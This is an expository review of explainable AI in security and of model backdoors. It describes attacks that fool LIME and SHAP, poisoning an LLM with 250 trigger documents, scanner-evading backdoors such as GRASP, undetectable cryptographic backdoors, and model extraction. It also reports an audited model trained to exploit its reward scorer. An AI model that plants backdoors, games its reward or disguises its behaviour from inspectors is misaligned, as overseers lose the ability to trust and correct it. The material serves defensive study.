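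Another case was Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending out part of its memory. Researchers had reported near-perfect detection on CIC-IDS-2017, a standard collection of simulated attacks, but it contains so few Heartbleed examples that a quarter of the data held only three. Trustee's tree identified Heartbleed by the size of the server's largest reply. Without that feature, it used the total time between packets, which was long because the people who recorded the attacks had left every connection open. Jacobs's team recorded 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed each connection after the server had leaked its data. The classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), detected none of them. The replies were about as large as before, so the tree's main rule should have caught them. Here too the tree exposed a real weakness but didn't fully describe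 the model.

An intrusion detector trained on the same collection had learned to tell attacks from harmless traffic by a counter that each packet carries and each router lowers by one. The counter differed because the attacks came from machines outside the test network and the harmless traffic from machines inside it. The detector scored 0.999 out of 1 in the original test, but when the team ran it on traffic from a university campus, it detected none of 1,344 denial-of-service flows (attempts to overwhelm a server).

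Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee to examine seven published models and found signs of such problems in all of them. They warn that seven models with public code and data can't represent the whole field. A tree without an obvious shortcut doesn't prove that the model is sound, and an expert still has to recognise when a rule makes no sense.

The underlying mistakes are common. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Unrepresentative data affected 90% of the papers at least partly, and 73% used information in training that a real system would not have had. The reviewers found clear evidence of shortcuts in only 20%, but they often couldn't judge because many papers did not explain their models' decisions.

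Comparing a detector with a simple rule can also reveal shortcuts. Arp's team tested Kitsune, a detector made of many small neural networks, on a recording of the Mirai malware spreading through household devices. A rule based only on the number of packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6% of the malicious packets, with false alarms on 0.1% of the harmless ones, while Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious packets. The recording was too easy a test because all harmless traffic seemed to stop when the attack began.

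In another experiment, the team compared programming contest entries that researchers use to train models to identify who wrote a program. Many contestants had pasted the same unused code into all their entries. Deleting it from the test files cut the accuracy of two leading methods by 48%. When the team also deleted it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original level, so the remaining code contained most of the information needed to identify who wrote each program.

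## Whether explanations help analysts, and how attackers use them

Explanations have helped developers find detectors that had learned the wrong thing. But the hospital's analyst has to clear a queue of alerts and has little time to study the model that raised them. A security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, receives an average of 3,832 alerts a day, or about one every 23 seconds, and analysts ignore 62% of them, according to figures cited in *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025).

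### What would count as help

An explanation helps an analyst if she sorts alerts faster without making more mistakes, or makes fewer mistakes in the same time. It should also raise her trust in the model only when the model is right. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that the agency's research aimed in part to help users understand a system's decisions and trust them "appropriately".

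Overall accuracy does not show whether an explanation helps analysts tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Suppose a detector gives 200 verdicts, of which 180 are right. Analysts accept 80% of the right verdicts and 80% of the wrong ones, and always reach the correct answer when they reject a wrong one. They decide 148 cases correctly, by accepting 144 right verdicts and rejecting 4 wrong ones.

A merely persuasive explanation might raise analysts' acceptance of all verdicts to 95%, which gives 171 + 1 = 172 correct decisions. An informative one might raise acceptance of right verdicts to 90% and lower acceptance of wrong ones to 50%, which gives 162 + 10 = 172. The totals are equal, but analysts catch only one of the detector's 20 errors with the persuasive explanation, compared with ten with the informative one. If an attacker then causes another 40 errors, analysts make 136 correct decisions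 with the persuasive explanation and 156 with the informative one.

A useful trial therefore has to include wrong verdicts and count separately how often people accept them. Asking analysts whether they like an explanation is not a substitute, because people may like a merely persuasive explanation as much as a helpful one.

### What analysts say they want

Over three months, Rastogi's team surveyed 248 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 24. During triage, the analysts wanted to know what to do next and whether an alert matched a known threat. They rarely mentioned using charts of feature contributions, the usual output of SHAP and LIME. Senior staff who hunt for hidden intruders wanted more detail about the model.

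Participants were also willing to accept explanations from less accurate models, as long as the explanations seemed relevant and cited evidence. One analyst reasoned that information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in about 60% of cases, but this doesn't account for the problems that wrong information might cause in the other 40%.

The study recorded participants' opinions rather than their decisions. It also relied partly on participants to recruit one another, which favours people with many professional contacts. The researchers propose an interface that adapts explanations to each analyst's role, and they report that it cut triage from 4.1 to 3.3 minutes per alert. This is weak evidence because they don't say how many people took part or how they measured the times.

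Language models can turn feature charts into readable prose. *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, a 2026 workshop paper by Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues, tested whether that prose is faithful. The researchers gave two language models a description of an intrusion detector, 50 rows of its data and 50 of its predictions, and asked which features mattered most. Across three datasets, GPT-5's top three features agreed with those from SHAP and LIME 67% of the time. The figure for GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model that can run locally, was 33%. On one dataset with only six features, GPT-OSS-20B also reached 33%, below the 50% that picking three at random would have given on average. Both models overrated the text a browser sends to identify itself, which hardly affected the detector.

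The explanations became much more faithful when the prompt included the SHAP and LIME results. The team then showed these versions to 38 people, only six of whom had advanced knowledge of security. Thirty-five preferred a language model's text to the charts alone. None of them had to decide whether an alert was real, so the result doesn't show whether the text leads to better decisions.

### Explained malware alerts in daily use

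Sandia National Laboratories, a US Department of Energy laboratory, tested explanations with a working security team. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added a tool to the software that 11 analysts used to check suspicious files. For each file, the tool used a version of SHAP to rank the ten features that had most influenced the malware classifier. The researchers recorded mouse clicks and case records for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it, without interrupting the analysts.

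The classifier raised 2,834 alerts in that time, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events that needed further work. They opened an older explanation tool in two of the nine events before the change and the new one in two of the eight after it. The team found no improvement in decision accuracy, and only one analyst answered the survey about trust.

Four opened explanations are far too few to show whether reading one helps. The study is better evidence of whether busy analysts read explanations at all. The tool was in a separate program from the main dashboard, and some analysts had missed the training. But Nyre-Yu and colleagues also concluded that they had started from a false premise. The classifier was one of several detection mechanisms, which often contradicted one another, and inspecting a file was usually quicker than working out why one of them had flagged it.

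The people who maintain the classifier were more interested. Their job is to find its mistakes and add the right examples to its training data, so they have reason to ask why it gave a particular answer. The three the researchers interviewed wanted the tool to show how certain the classifier was, which it did not. *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, says that explanations do not reduce false alarms by themselves, but that people can reduce false alarms by adjusting thresholds and rules in response to the explanations.

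### Trials that measured decisions

The largest controlled trial tested a Microsoft product that classifies emails reported as suspected phishing and gives a short written reason for each verdict. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 outside analysts, who each sorted 25 emails, to three groups. The control group of 52 worked without AI. A second group of 56 saw the AI's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it classified as malicious came first in their queue. The remaining 59 got the emails in the same order but did not know that an AI had chosen it.

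The AI had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono, who works at Microsoft, planted two mistakes in each queue. He relabelled one harmless email as malicious and one malicious email as harmless, and gave a plausible but false reason for each label. The table shows how often analysts reached the same answer as the AI. The control group never saw the AI's verdicts.

| AI's verdict | Analysts who saw it | Control group |
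|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Not malicious, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Not malicious, wrong | 46% | 17% |

For emails that the AI called malicious, the differences are small enough to be due to chance. For those it called harmless, agreement rose by 21 points when the AI was right and by 29 when it was wrong. This resembles the effect of the persuasive explanation in the example. The trial cannot show whether the written reasons caused the increase, because analysts always received the verdict and the reason together. The verdict was on the main screen, but the reason was in a separate file that some analysts may never have opened.

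Bono reports that analysts with the AI found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. For this figure, he assumes that analysts skip every email the AI has cleared and that the AI makes no mistakes. He attributes 83% of the gain to the shorter queue and 17% to the AI's verdicts and reasons. The gain falls to 3.1 times if the AI misses a fifth of malicious emails, a fifth of its alarms are false and a fifth of all emails are malicious.

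The product already closes the emails it considers harmless. Bono defends this by arguing that analysts would mostly agree with its verdicts. But analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict caught 54% of the errors. Suppose staff report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the AI misses 24. At the trial's rates, analysts who checked the 880 cleared emails would find about 13 of the 24, but they would also raise about 120 false alarms. Skipping the check saves a great deal of work but misses attacks that analysts would have caught.

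A language model that closes false alarms can also close alerts about real attacks, and how often it does so depends on the model. In test runs described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of false alarms. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it could see evidence of an attack, and 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks disappeared from the analysts' queue altogether.

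*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four kinds of explanation. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each kind. One kind, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have changed the model's recommendation, such as an address being absent from a list of known threats. Another, the combined version, showed a confidence bar with a written reason behind it.

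| Explanation | Correct decisions | Seconds per alert | Mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reason | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence bar and written reason | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices tended to accept them uncritically. Counterfactuals took more effort but led to better decisions, perhaps because people had to test the model's logic themselves. The study can rank the four designs, but it had no condition without an explanation, so it cannot show that any of them works better than a verdict alone. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, and she calls the sample small.

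An assistant can also help without recommending an answer. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes one that suggests which information to look at and uses SHAP to show evidence for and against each type of attack. Thirteen people who were not security analysts classified alerts 21.1% more accurately with it and took 24% less time. The gains may come from the choice of information, the SHAP evidence or both.

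None of these three trials gave practising analysts the same verdicts with and without an explanation, which is the comparison a buyer needs. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reviewed 97 papers from all fields, not just security, that tested explanations on people, and still called such evaluations "rather sparse".

### What DARPA's programme learned

DARPA's XAI programme (2017 to 2021) required its research teams to test explanations on users. In their retrospective, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) concluded that users preferred decisions with explanations to decisions alone. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the mental effort of reading them could make performance worse.

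Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, paired people with an AI in the strategy game StarCraft 2. Players defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to the AI, which was good in some situations and bad in others. After studying explanations of the AI's earlier moves, players were better at predicting when it would do well, and their scores improved. The team found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations.

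This is the kind of trust DARPA wanted, but the players had time to study the AI between games. The team's first version of the task failed because the AI was too complex for anyone to learn enough about it in about an hour. Many players also arrived with firm, mistaken ideas from other computer games, which explanations often failed to correct.

An earlier experiment produced no sensible explanations. The team had trained an AI to play the arcade game Amidar, and it seemed to dodge enemies skilfully, but its score collapsed when the team removed enemies or moved the player. The AI had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so it had no general rule for an explanation to describe.

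### Models that behave well under examination

Over-trust becomes more dangerous if someone can choose what an explanation shows. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a faulty model when it came with a misleading explanation than when it came with none.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how the maker of a model can falsify its explanations. Both methods query the model on altered copies of an input, and many of these copies look unlike any real input. A network connection with no packets and 5,000 bytes, for example, cannot exist. The maker trains a second classifier to recognise such copies and combines two rules:

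answer(x) = hidden rule(x), if x looks real
answer(x) = innocent rule(x), if x looks altered

The model always follows the hidden rule on real inputs, but the explanation mostly describes the innocent rule because the altered copies trigger that one. A vendor could use this to hide that its detector blocks a competitor's software.

The researchers tested the method on data about criminal defendants, with a hidden rule that depended only on race. LIME identified race as the most important feature until they added the disguise, and then it identified an irrelevant feature instead. The disguise also worked on SHAP, but less well.

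One repair is to generate altered copies that resemble real inputs, but this works only as long as the second classifier cannot distinguish the copies from real inputs. Checking faithfulness by removing the top-ranked features may not expose the deception, because this test also creates unusual inputs. Trustee, which imitates a whole model with a decision tree, is harder to deceive in this way because it learns from the model's outputs on real data.

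### Changing the explanation but not the decision

An attacker who controls only the input can also falsify an explanation. For example, a malware author who cannot avoid detection might still make the alert appear to be based on something harmless. A hospital analyst might then release the file.

A toy detector shows why this is possible. Its score is the larger of two features, x₁ for disk encryption and x₂ for unusual file length. At x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.50, the score is 0.51 and its slopes are 1 and 0, so a gradient explanation attributes the whole score to encryption. If the attacker lowers x₁ by 0.01 and raises x₂ by 0.01, the score is still 0.51, but the slopes are now 0 and 1, so the explanation attributes the whole score to file length.

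Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, found similar instability in image classifiers. They randomly changed pixel values by up to eight brightness steps, the same bound that researchers use on CIFAR-10. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, and changes designed to disrupt the explanation altered it more. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, chose what the explanation would show. They altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that the classifier's output hardly changed, but the map of important pixels showed text stating that it had been manipulated.

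Dombrowski's team traced the problem to sharp bends in the network's output, like the one where x₁ equals x₂ in the toy detector. They proposed smoothing the bends when computing explanations. The toy score can be written as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the repair replaces ReLU(z) with

(1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A smaller β gives a smoother curve. With β = 10, the slopes are 0.52 and 0.48 before the attack and 0.48 and 0.52 after it, so the explanation barely changes. But it now describes a smoothed version of the detector, which makes it somewhat less faithful to the detector that makes the decisions.

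These experiments used photographs, so the measured effects may not carry over to malware, which has to keep working after the change.

### What explanations give away

Explanations can reveal a model to outsiders. An attacker who sees only scores needs 1,001 queries to copy a linear detector with 1,000 features, while a gradient explanation reveals all 1,000 weights in one query.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this to neural networks with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a weighted sum of its neurons:

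f(x) = Σ aᵢ · ReLU(wᵢ · x)

Only neurons with a positive input contribute to the gradient, so the gradient is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over those neurons. When a small step in the input switches on one more neuron, the gradient changes by that neuron's aᵢwᵢ. An attacker who collects these changes can recover the network piece by piece. The number of queries needed grows with the number of neurons but does not depend on the number of input features. In the team's experiments, copying a model from gradients took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying it from predictions.

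Attributions can also help an attacker corrupt a detector before anyone installs it. Security companies often train detectors on files from outsiders. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, used SHAP to find feature values that a detector associates with harmless software. They added a combination of these values to harmless training files, which were still labeled correctly. A detector trained on the files learned to treat the combination as a sign of safety, so malware that carried it could get through. In some tests, altering 1% of the training files let most such malware pass.

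### Showing explanations only to defenders

Defenders can keep explanations inside the security team. This works well against the copying attack, which needs explanations for many inputs chosen by the attacker. A list of the top ten features, such as the one at Sandia, also reveals much less than a full gradient. Alshudukhi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Generation Lightweight Explainable AI for Cybersecurity*, discuss differential privacy as a further protection, but the noise it adds makes explanations less exact for defenders too.

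Explanations are harder to keep secret when a product is on sale, because a criminal can buy a licence and see what any customer sees. Some explanations must also be shared outside the security team. Alshudukhi and colleagues point to European data protection law, which requires organisations to disclose information about automated decisions.

Attackers can also produce their own explanations. LIME and SHAP need only black-box access, and an attacker can also train a copy of the detector and study the copy. Warnecke's team trained such copies for legitimate users, and the copies' explanations only partly matched those of the original detectors. Withholding explanations therefore makes an attacker's work slower and less precise but does not prevent it.

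Keeping explanations secret also does not stop anyone from falsifying them, because a dishonest vendor controls the model and a malware author controls the file. Secrecy only makes it harder for the malware author to check whether the deception worked.

Restricting access to explanations may still do defenders little harm. The analysts at Sandia rarely opened them, while the few people who maintained the classifier had a use for them. A vendor could give full attributions to its maintainers, who can test them against the weights and real files. It could show analysts the evidence in the file itself, which they can check without trusting the model.

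## Searching a model's internals for planted behaviour

A hospital that downloads a free language model or buys a detector from a small vendor gets weights that someone else trained. The model may pass every test and still contain a backdoor, because the testers don't know the trigger that activates it. Attribution methods don't help much, since they explain a decision on an input the analyst already has. The hospital needs a way to inspect the model itself before anyone relies on it.

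IARPA's TrojAI programme was the largest attempt to detect backdoors planted in AI models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) counts 19,264 models built for the programme, roughly half of them with backdoors. NIST tested research teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen.

### How 250 documents plant a backdoor

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds examples that pair a trigger with the behaviour he wants, and the model learns the pairing along with its ordinary task. If the model is trained on web pages, he can publish the examples himself. Some large data sets are stored across many web domains. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and change what later users download.

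Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion weights and 260 billion tokens of training text, 0.1% is about 155,000 documents averaging 1,680 tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that 250 were enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

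The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents were enough even though the largest models saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the team taught a model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned one to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger.

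Gibberish does little harm, and 13 billion weights is small for a language model today. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The results still undermine the idea that a huge training set protects a model by diluting poisoned data.

### Working back to the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 for image classifiers, reconstructs the trigger by optimisation. It assumes that in a backdoored classifier a small patch is enough to push any picture into the attacker's chosen class, while reaching any other class takes a larger change. It works as follows:

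1. Choose a class t, a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel.
2. Apply both to a set of clean pictures: x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ.
3. Follow the gradient to reduce L(f(x′), t) + λ·Σ|m|. The first term falls as more pictures land in class t, and the second keeps the mask small.
4. Repeat for every class and compare the sizes of the masks.

Suppose that nine classes need masks of 84, 90, 95, 98, 102, 105, 110, 118 and 121 pixels, and the tenth needs only 12. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that distance by 1.48 gives 14.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The tenth class is 88 pixels below the median, or 5.9 times this unit, and the method flags any class more than 2 units below.

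The search is slow when a model has many classes or each picture contains many objects. Older scanners of this type averaged 50 hours per model on object detectors, which find and label several things in one photograph. The TrojAI programme allowed ten minutes, and ODSCAN, written for the programme, kept within that limit by dropping unpromising candidates early.

False alarms were a persistent problem. A clean model may have learned to associate grass with cows, so a patch of grass changes its answer much as a planted trigger would. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural trojans. An attacker can exploit them, but they don't show that anyone tampered with the model.

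The method also fails against attackers who prepare for it. One of TrojAI's teams devised GRASP, which reshapes the model around the trigger so that a gradient search misses the trigger but the backdoor still works.

Text is harder to search than images, for both inspectors and attackers. BAIT, which ranked first in TrojAI's language model round, looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed sentence has also learned to continue it from its opening. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty regardless of the prompt. It can therefore find only backdoors that produce a fixed text.

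### Classifying models by their weights

Weight analysis doesn't run the suspect model at all. It treats whole models as the things to classify:

1. Collect many models of a similar kind, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. Summarise each layer's weights by numbers such as the largest, the smallest, the average and the spread. Add the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its inputs in different directions.
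3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and classify it.

A backdoor can leave traces because the model has to assign every picture with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, whatever else the picture shows. In many image classifiers, that class therefore has unusually large positive weights in the last layer, and their sum stands out from the sums for other classes.

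Comparing weights one by one is harder because a network's neurons can be reordered without changing what it computes. To address this, one TrojAI team sorted the weights in each layer by size. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten-digit networks trained from random weights. But in models derived from public ones, the order of the weights carried useful information, and sorting lowered the AUC for one design from 1.00 to 0.80.

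Weight analysis is fast once someone has trained the classifier, but the training needs a large and varied collection of example models. It also yields only a score, so a hospital that gets a high one has no specific fault to show the vendor. Trigger reconstruction can produce a patch that the hospital can paste on a picture to see the model fail.

### Detection rates in TrojAI

The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in several rounds. The trigger reconstruction column includes some related tests that also run the model. A dash means they list no figure.

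| Kind of model | Round | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Game-playing agents | July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question-answering models | August 2023 | – | 0.97 |
| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
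| Detectors of malware's network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | – |

Performance depended heavily on the test. Weight analysis scored 21 points lower on the object detectors of February 2023 than on those of August 2022, which came from less varied designs and data. It also became less accurate as models grew, since a large network has many spare weights in which a backdoor can be hidden. Backdoor detectors tended to overfit to the round they were built for, and adapting one from images to text took substantial new work.

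The perfect score for language models comes from a test set of only twelve models. A detector that misjudged one model in ten would still get all twelve right 28% of the time. BAIT also reports an average AUC of 0.98 on a larger collection of 125 models, most of which its developers had fine-tuned.

All the backdoors in the official language model test worked more than 95% of the time. When the programme's evaluators ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. In the question-answering round, by contrast, a similar change typically lowered detectors' scores by less than 0.05. An unreliable backdoor may still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

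By the time of TrojAI's final report, scans of public model repositories with the program's methods had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Criminals have uploaded models there that run malicious code when someone loads them, an attack that requires no hidden trigger.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Inspectors can also monitor a network's internal values as it processes an input. The simplest tool for this is the linear probe, which Anthropic uses as a low-compute filter before its safeguard classifier. To build one, a researcher runs the model on two sets of inputs, averages the internal values for each set and subtracts one average from the other.

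Suppose a layer has two values, which average (3, 1) when a backdoor is active and (1, 2) otherwise. The difference between these averages is (2, −1), so the probe's score is twice the first value minus the second. The averages score 5 and 0, and the threshold is halfway between them, at 2.5. A new input with the values (2.8, 1.2) scores 4.4, which is above the threshold, so the probe classifies the backdoor as active.

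TrojAI's evaluators trained probes for the backdoors in 40 language models. At the best layer, the probes averaged an AUC of 0.935, and the signal was usually near full strength by the fourth of 32 layers. Probes worked almost perfectly (0.998) when training had placed the planted response directly after the trigger, and less well (0.865) when the response could come anywhere later.

However, the evaluators knew the triggers, which a hospital would not. Probes trained on generic examples may sometimes work without this knowledge. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when a planted backdoor was about to act, with an AUC above 0.99, although their training examples contained no information about the trigger.

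Sparse autoencoders are meant to work without labelled examples. A single internal value usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so it is hard to interpret alone. The autoencoder is a small additional network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites the layer's values h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training reduces the total of this sum's error and a penalty, λ·Σ|fᵢ|, which pushes most of the amounts fᵢ to zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry and give it a name, such as "legal language". An inspector might look for an entry that should not be in the model, but an entry for a trigger is unlikely to form unless the autoencoder's training text contains something similar.

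In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether these dictionaries help to recognise harmful intent in users' prompts. A probe that used a few meaningful entries coped worse with unfamiliar inputs than one that used all the raw values, the opposite of what they expected. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, reports that the test used new kinds of jailbreak and that ordinary probes were nearly perfect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, likewise found no consistent advantage over simple methods across many data sets.

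*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on networks with random weights often score about as well on the usual measures as those trained on real models. A high score therefore does not prove that the entries in an autoencoder's dictionary reflect anything the model learned.

These comparisons favour probes because the researchers had labelled examples of what they wanted to find. Anthropic set a harder task in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Its researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations with the model. The fourth team,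 which could only query the model, failed.

The exercise shows that people can find a planted objective without being told what it is. It doesn't show how much access to the weights helped compared with access to the training data, which matters because open-weight models are usually released without that data. A hidden objective also affects many ordinary answers, while a backdoor may affect none until its trigger appears.

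### Scanners for open-weight language models

Microsoft's 2026 scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on language models' tendency to memorise unusual training text. It lets the suspect model generate text freely, which may reveal pieces of the poisoned examples, and reconstructs the trigger from them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 20%. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and backdoors in models trained not to react to inexact versions of the trigger.

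*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responds to an obsessive tone instead of a fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model wrote freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it.

Another scanner looks for the trigger using only the model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fixed the detection rule before building new backdoors, which guards against tuning the rule to the test. The rule identified a correct piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty aimed at the rule, and the trigger no longer ranked first overall. It still ranked first in some part of every model, so the weights still contained the information, but the rule did not select it.

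A scanner can also detect every backdoored model and still be of little use if it flags the clean ones too. In a test of eight models, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) correctly identified all three that were backdoored, but it labelled the five clean ones "suspicious". A hospital using it would have had to investigate every model it scanned.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

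*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that there are backdoors no scanner can detect. Its first construction uses a digital signature, the technique that lets a computer check who issued a software update. Only the owner of a secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, but anyone can verify it.

The attacker plants a backdoor by adding a signature check to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves as before. The attacker can activate the backdoor by making small changes to an input that encode a signature. A tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Testing by queries therefore fails to detect the backdoor, though someone who inspects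 the model's internals might notice the added check.

The second construction hides the backdoor from people who can read everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a family of learning methods that begin by drawing random features. The attacker uses the agreed method and data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. No efficient test can distinguish these numbers from ordinary ones.

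Both results assume, as most modern cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. They also assume that the attacker controls the training, so they don't show that backdoors planted by slipping 250 poisoned documents into a data set are undetectable. The white-box result covers particular learning methods, not deep networks in general. The second construction also doesn't work against a customer who trains the model with random numbers of his own choosing. But if a hospital accepts a finished model, a clean scan can't guarantee that the model has no backdoor.

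### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The proof rules out detection, but a defender may still be able to make the backdoor harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues studied this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025). If the task has a suitable mathematical structure, the defender can obtain the answer for an input without ever showing that input to the model. For a linear function such as f(x) = 2x, he picks a random number r and uses

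f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To find f(3) with r = 5, he asks the model for f(8) and f(5), gets 16 and 10, and subtracts to get 6. If 3 was the trigger, the model never received it as an input. Nobody knows of a comparable structure in malware detection or language, so the hospital can't use this method directly.

Practical methods alter the model instead. Selective amnesia, from one of the TrojAI teams, first retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it loses both its ordinary task and the backdoor. It then retrains the model on a few correctly labelled examples, which restores only the ordinary task because none of them contains the trigger.

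TrojAI scored such repairs by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success rate they removed by the share of the model's accuracy they kept. A repair that cuts that rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One method, which corrects an image classifier's internal values as it runs, scored at least 0.94. The best score for language models on the leaderboard in late December 2024 was 0.52.

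Repairs can also lower the accuracy of a model that never had a backdoor, and a hospital that can't detect backdoors doesn't know whether its model needed the repair. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. They recommend checking where a model and its data came from, filtering its inputs and monitoring it in use.

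## Copying a model through its answers

A vendor that keeps its detector on its own servers and guards the weight file well can still have the model copied, because every answer it sells carries some information about the weights. Researchers use the term "model extraction" for two kinds of theft. An attacker may calculate the weights from the answers, or may collect a great many answers and train a second model to respond the same way, without learning the original weights. Exact calculation has so far worked on small models and on one layer of large ones. Imitation works on some of the largest models on sale, and in 2026 it became a subject of dispute between governments.

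### Solving for the weights

A linear classifier with d features has d weights and one constant, so an attacker has d + 1 unknowns to find. Many such classifiers report a probability p, which they compute from the score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The attacker can reverse this, because log(p / (1 − p)) equals the score. Each query then gives one linear equation, and d + 1 well-chosen queries give enough equations to solve for the d weights and the constant. Suppose a detector with two features answers 0.622 for the input (0, 0), 0.924 for (1, 0) and 0.378 for (0, 1). The corresponding scores are 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5. The first score is the constant, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights, 2 and −1.

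Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method on Amazon's machine learning service. They copied one model with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. Solving equations doesn't work on decision trees, so the team copied two trees from a service called BigML by searching for their branches, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. A limit on queries does little to stop attacks that need so few. All four copies agreed on every input tested with the originals, which the team had trained in its own accounts.

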